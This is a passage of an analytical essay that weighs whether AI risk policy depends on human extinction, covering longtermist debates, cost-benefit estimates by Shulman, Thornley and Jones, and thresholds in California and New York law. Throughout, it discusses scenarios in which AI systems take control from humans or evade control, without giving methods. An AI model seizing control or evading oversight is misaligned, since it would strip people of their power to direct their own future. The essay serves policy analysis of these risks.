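Hutchinson suggests several reasons for the shift. Today's AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected, which makes a takeover by AI with completely alien aims seem less likely. AI progress has been fast but gradual, so some people have had time to plan how to control very powerful systems, while governments have not had time to adapt. Hutchinson also thinks the US government is less respectful of the separation of powers and more opposed to AI safety laws than people might have expected.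 The shift could also have social causes, because campaigners can build a broader coalition around preventing dictatorship than around preventing extinction.

The philosopher William MacAskill replied that AI safety is not really about preventing extinction in the sense that matters for the long-run future. He gave humans a better than 50 percent chance, and perhaps 80 percent or more, of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowered them. He expected AI to spread through space whether or not humans survived, so he thought the issue was who would guide the future rather than whether there would be one. He also thought that even if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable.

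MacAskill therefore estimated a less than 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He estimated a more than 50 percent chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth's civilisation, though he said this second figure matters somewhat less because such effects are hard to predict. The prediction about another intelligent species is especially hard to check because a species with advanced technology has evolved on Earth only once.

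Tristan Katz objected that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. Ben Millwood questioned whether extinction is as special as Hutchinson thinks. Like the "time of perils" reply to Thorstad, Hutchinson's argument depends on the hope that the risk will later fall and stay low. People who expect the risk to fall often point to space settlement, but Millwood noted that settlement might also make ideas and social structures permanent. In that case, who is in control when settlement begins could matter as much as whether humans survive until then.

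The evidence that longtermists have changed their priorities is weak. MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, who ranked human power concentration first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth among nine areas. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. The survey also can't show a change over time. He estimated that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as work on human power concentration. Tobias Häberli agreed that there had been a recent shift, but remembered more discussion of positive futures a decade ago than two or three years ago. If he is right, longtermists may partly be returning to older interests.

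Hutchinson remained unsure but was inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat higher priority than before, and worried that this inclination came partly from deferring to the prevailing mood.

### How three moral views rank the outcomes

The table ranks four outcomes from best (1) to worst (4). Human control requires survivors, so the outcome with mass death and human control leaves 1 percent of people alive. The rankings assume that these survivors would probably recover, that an AI takeover would be permanent and leave people little of their future, and that extinction would leave no valuable successors.

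| Outcome | Humanity's long-run future | People now alive | Survival of the human species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few die, humans keep control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% die, survivors keep control | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Few die, AI takes control | 3 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Everyone dies, human control ends | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, the order of the middle two depends on whether survivors would be more likely to die out on their own or under AI rule. The gap between third and fourth place is small for someone focused on the long-run future, who sees most of the loss in the takeover itself, and for someone focused on living people, who sees most of it in the first 99 percent of deaths. It is by far the largest gap in the table for someone who wants the human species to survive.

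## Does the policy case for reducing AI risk need extinction?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the danger to people alive today already justifies far more spending to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI than governments now provide. Their argument doesn't depend on the value of people who might live in ten thousand years, which governments rarely use as a basis for policy.

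They see two faults in the longtermist argument as a guide for governments. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also require governments to impose extreme burdens on their citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove a government that did so. Such a government might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation.

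### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley consider only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the forecasters' usual 10 percent of humanity. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 percent, which is equivalent to 1.85 percent per decade. At least five in every nine people would die in such a disaster, so an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

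They then list measures the US government could fund for a decade, including prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost below $400 billion and judge that the measures would cut the chance of a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points, times 5/9, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
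2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The $7 million is the low end of the official US range in 2021 for the value of a statistical life, the sum governments assign to preventing one expected death. The discount is also harsh, because it assumes the government pays everything at the start and gets all the benefit at the end. Americans already alive in 2025 would get about 80 percent of the years of life saved, and that share alone is worth $517 billion, more than the cost. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

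The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement, not a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a disaster this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it is low if their own estimate of the risk is right, because the measures would only have to remove about a twentieth of that risk.

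But Ord's 10 percent for AI is an estimate of existential catastrophe, so it includes takeovers that leave people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a chance of at least 5 billion deaths. The tournament's superforecasters put the combined chance that the same three causes would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 7 percent. Spread evenly, that is 0.9 percent per decade, and many of those disasters would kill far fewer than 5 billion people. On the superforecasters' figures, the measures would have to remove more than a ninth of the risk, which is much harder.

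AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and most of the rest is for pandemics. The whole package could therefore pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing. By the same method, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a disaster that killed 5 billion people. It's hard to be confident that well-chosen research would have a lower chance than that.

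The pandemic measures have firmer support than the AI measures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, so analysts can use past frequency to estimate the risk. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so the case for spending to reduce AI risk depends on forecasts.

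### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also leaves out future generations. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. The sum makes more sense given that it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over one or two decades, it is between 5 and 10 percent of income a year.

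People should spend that much only if the spending works. Jones derives a rule for the best share of income to spend, s:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

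The full model gives higher figures. In its main version, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

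In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Under the main version's other assumptions, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls below about a quarter of a percent. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at only 0.03 percent. Someone who trusted them and worried only about extinction would conclude from Jones's model that nobody should spend anything yet.

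The model does not require everyone to die, however, because its selfish person wants to avoid their own death and loses just as much by dying in a disaster that others survive. The superforecasters' medians imply a further 0.70 percent chance of an AI catastrophe short of extinction by 2050. If such catastrophes killed a third of humanity on average, they would bring a person's total risk of death from AI to about 0.26 percent, just enough to make some spending worthwhile.

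### How many of the expected deaths come from extinction?

The dollar value of reducing AI risk depends on how many people the disaster would kill. Suppose a policy cuts by 0.1 percentage points the chance that AI kills 10 percent of the 340 million people in the United States, which saves 34,000 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million per life for analyses that use 2025 prices, so the policy is worth about $483 billion before discounting. An equal cut in the chance of human extinction saves 340,000 US lives in expectation and is worth about $4.8 trillion, ten times as much only because extinction kills ten times as many people.

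Extinction is also less likely, so its share of the expected deaths depends on how deadly the other catastrophes are. Of the superforecasters' 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, extinction makes up 0.38 points, which leaves 1.75 percent for catastrophes with survivors. If those kill a share m of humanity on average, the expected share killed is:

0.38% + 1.75% × m

The two parts are equal when m is 0.38 ÷ 1.75, or about 22 percent. The same division for other forecasts from the tournament gives:

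| Forecast | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | Average share killed at which both contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 1.75% | 22% |
| AI experts, AI by 2100 | 3% | 9% | 33% |
| Superforecasters, AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.70% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% | 3.93% | 2% |

Every catastrophe counted here kills more than 10 percent of people, so catastrophes with survivors must cause most of the expected deaths in the last two rows. In the first two rows, extinction causes most of the expected deaths unless the typical catastrophe with survivors kills well over 10 percent of people. The figures are rough because they come from subtracting one group median from another.

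A government that cared only about its living citizens would still have reason to consider extinction from AI. If lesser AI catastrophes killed 15 percent of people on average, the superforecasters' median estimates would imply that extinction accounts for nearly 60 percent of expected deaths from AI disasters by 2100. Leaving extinction out as too speculative would then more than halve the estimated benefit of preventing those disasters.

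### Can extinction have a price?

The legal scholar Richard Posner tried to put a dollar value on human extinction before AI was a common worry. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes his analysis of a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Posner valued each life at $50,000, or $300 trillion for all of humanity, then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. He concluded that the accelerator had a net cost of $100 million and might not be worth running.

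Applying the official American value of $14.2 million per life to all 8.2 billion people now alive gives about $116,000 trillion, almost 400 times Posner's figure before he doubled it. The value he chose for a life therefore affected his result far more than the doubling, which was meant to allow for the future. *The Black Hole Case* calls the analysis fragile and questions why he based the value of a life on what people pay to avoid very unlikely deaths.

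That objection is weaker against a policy that changes each person's risk by a small fraction of a percent, since governments calculate the value of a statistical life from choices about risks of that size. It is stronger when the risk is large, because few people would accept certain death for $14.2 million and a population can't pay more than it earns.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects putting a price on disasters that allow no recovery. It measures harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent harm is infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit could outweigh the risk.

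Treating extinction as infinitely bad would make the difference between mass death and extinction decisive, because humanity might recover if some people survive. But this method can't rank options that all carry some chance of extinction. Building advanced AI might kill everyone, while refusing to build it might leave humanity without a defence against an engineered pandemic. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so a government still has to compare the probabilities. The loss from extinction is also finite, though very large, because humanity will eventually die out anyway.

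### Where laws and companies set the threshold

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the question by setting thresholds far below extinction. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

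The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has had the same thresholds since the governor signed an amendment in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Rule | Threshold | What it leads to |
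|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Large developers publish safety plans, and developers report serious incidents |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | The company requires safeguards for models that could cause such harm |
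| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | No number of deaths | Companies that sign it assess and reduce risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide; human extinction, defined separately | The government assesses both kinds of risk |

A disaster that killed 10 percent of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as the death threshold in the California and New York laws. Any AI system that could cause extinction would easily exceed that threshold, so supporters of these laws don't need to agree on whether extinction is likely. A legislator who rejects p(doom) estimates entirely can still vote for the laws out of concern about cyberattacks.

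An AI takeover without deaths fits the California and New York definitions less well. They would cover it only if it seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, though a takeover would probably do at least one of these. Both states also exclude lawful federal government activity, so a lawful military operation that used AI to kill thousands of people would not count.

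A low threshold also doesn't establish how careful companies should be. California's legislators wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and safeguards adequate against an incident with 60 victims may be far too weak against one with billions. New York's largest fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums may be reasonable for a missing document, but they are tiny next to the losses Shulman and Thornley or Jones consider.

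Only the federal Act separates catastrophe from extinction, and it doesn't regulate anyone. Its main requirement, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*, is a report to Congress every ten years that estimates both risks over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues carried out the first assessment in 2024. Ten years is a long gap for AI, given that Metaculus forecasters took only about a year to more than halve their estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would be a near-extinction.

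### Decisions that do depend on extinction

Extinction matters most when a government has to rank AI against other dangers. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe and AI was more likely to cause extinction. If nuclear and AI catastrophes short of extinction each killed 22 percent of people on average, the expected deaths by 2100 would be about 77 million from nuclear weapons and 63 million from AI. A government that counted only present lives would then rank nuclear weapons first. The ranking would reverse if those catastrophes killed less than about 14 percent on average, or if the government gave extinction extra weight because it would also prevent future lives.

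Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists would rank nuclear war lower. They quote Ord's estimates of a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1 percent chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A longtermist government with a fixed budget would probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

They expect this to make little difference to existential risk, because a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the best measures against AI and pandemics. Further measures would also overlap with those, so they would reduce the risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape remove half a percentage point.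 If an early-warning system has already halved the chance that an escape causes a catastrophe, the same laboratories remove only a quarter of a point.

Refuges are an exception. A bunker stocked to let a few hundred people survive and rebuild could prevent extinction, but it would save almost nobody now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest governments should also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, as US agencies have sometimes done. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

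Their argument works better for spending than for restrictions on AI. A research grant costs each taxpayer a little, while a pause could delay medicines and economic growth that people alive today would enjoy. Jones studied this kind of choice in an earlier paper. In it, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If AI also lowers mortality, people may reasonably accept a fairly large risk.

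Suppose advanced AI would cure cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and a pause would delay the cure by one year. How much would the pause have to reduce the chance of extinction to save more lives than the delay would lose?

| Lives that count | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| The 8.2 billion people now alive | 0.12 percentage points |
| Those people and 100 billion future people, at full weight | 0.009 percentage points |

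To be justified on the first row, the pause would have to remove about a third of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk, or about a twenty-fifth of the AI experts' 3 percent. On the second row, it would have to remove only a fortieth of the risk, even using the superforecasters' lower estimate. The value placed on future generations can therefore decide the case for a pause, though it hardly affects the case for a research budget. A pause that only postponed the danger by a year would not be justified on either row.

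Vermeer, of the RAND team, advised against halting AI development after concluding that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. That conclusion weakens the case for a halt, but people might also want one to prevent disasters that leave survivors. Using the superforecasters' median estimates, and assuming such a disaster would kill 22 percent of humanity on average, the expected toll by 2100 is about 32 million deaths, roughly as many as cancer causes in three years. A halt that prevented most of those deaths could be worth a delay of a year or two even if extinction were impossible, though it is unclear whether any halt could prevent that many.

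### Should campaigners say "extinction"?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability and did not mention disasters that some people would survive. The two comparisons are a little odd, because the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war and pandemics were much more likely to kill a large share of humanity than to kill everyone.

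The word "extinction" is useful in a campaign because everyone understands it and nobody can suppose that they or their country would be spared. It also suits people who, like Soares and Yudkowsky, expect a misaligned superintelligence to leave no survivors.

A warning of extinction suits other people worried about AI less well. Greenblatt thinks three in four AI takeovers would leave some humans alive, so it would describe only a minority of the futures he fears. Critics can also easily answer it by arguing, as RAND's researchers did, that some people would survive almost anything. An audience may then wrongly conclude there is little to worry about.

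Some people in AI safety would rather talk about a "violent takeover" than extinction. The phrase covers outcomes in which AI systems kill many people and rule the rest, so a speaker who uses it doesn't have to argue that AI would kill even the last few thousand survivors. But it leaves out nonviolent takeovers and disasters in which people use AI as a weapon. It also doesn't indicate how many people would die, and to some listeners it may sound more like a film plot than extinction does.

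Cost-benefit arguments avoid both terms and can persuade officials who must show that a programme is worth its cost, but they are probably worse slogans because many voters would find them dull or cold. Shulman and Thornley propose cost-benefit analysis as a test of which measures to fund, so campaigners could accept the test and still describe the danger more vividly.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks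 but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them much more in every case.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about politics, where attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software. The survey also showed people only a few headlines, so we can't infer from it how legislators, newspapers or funders would divide their time after years of such warnings.
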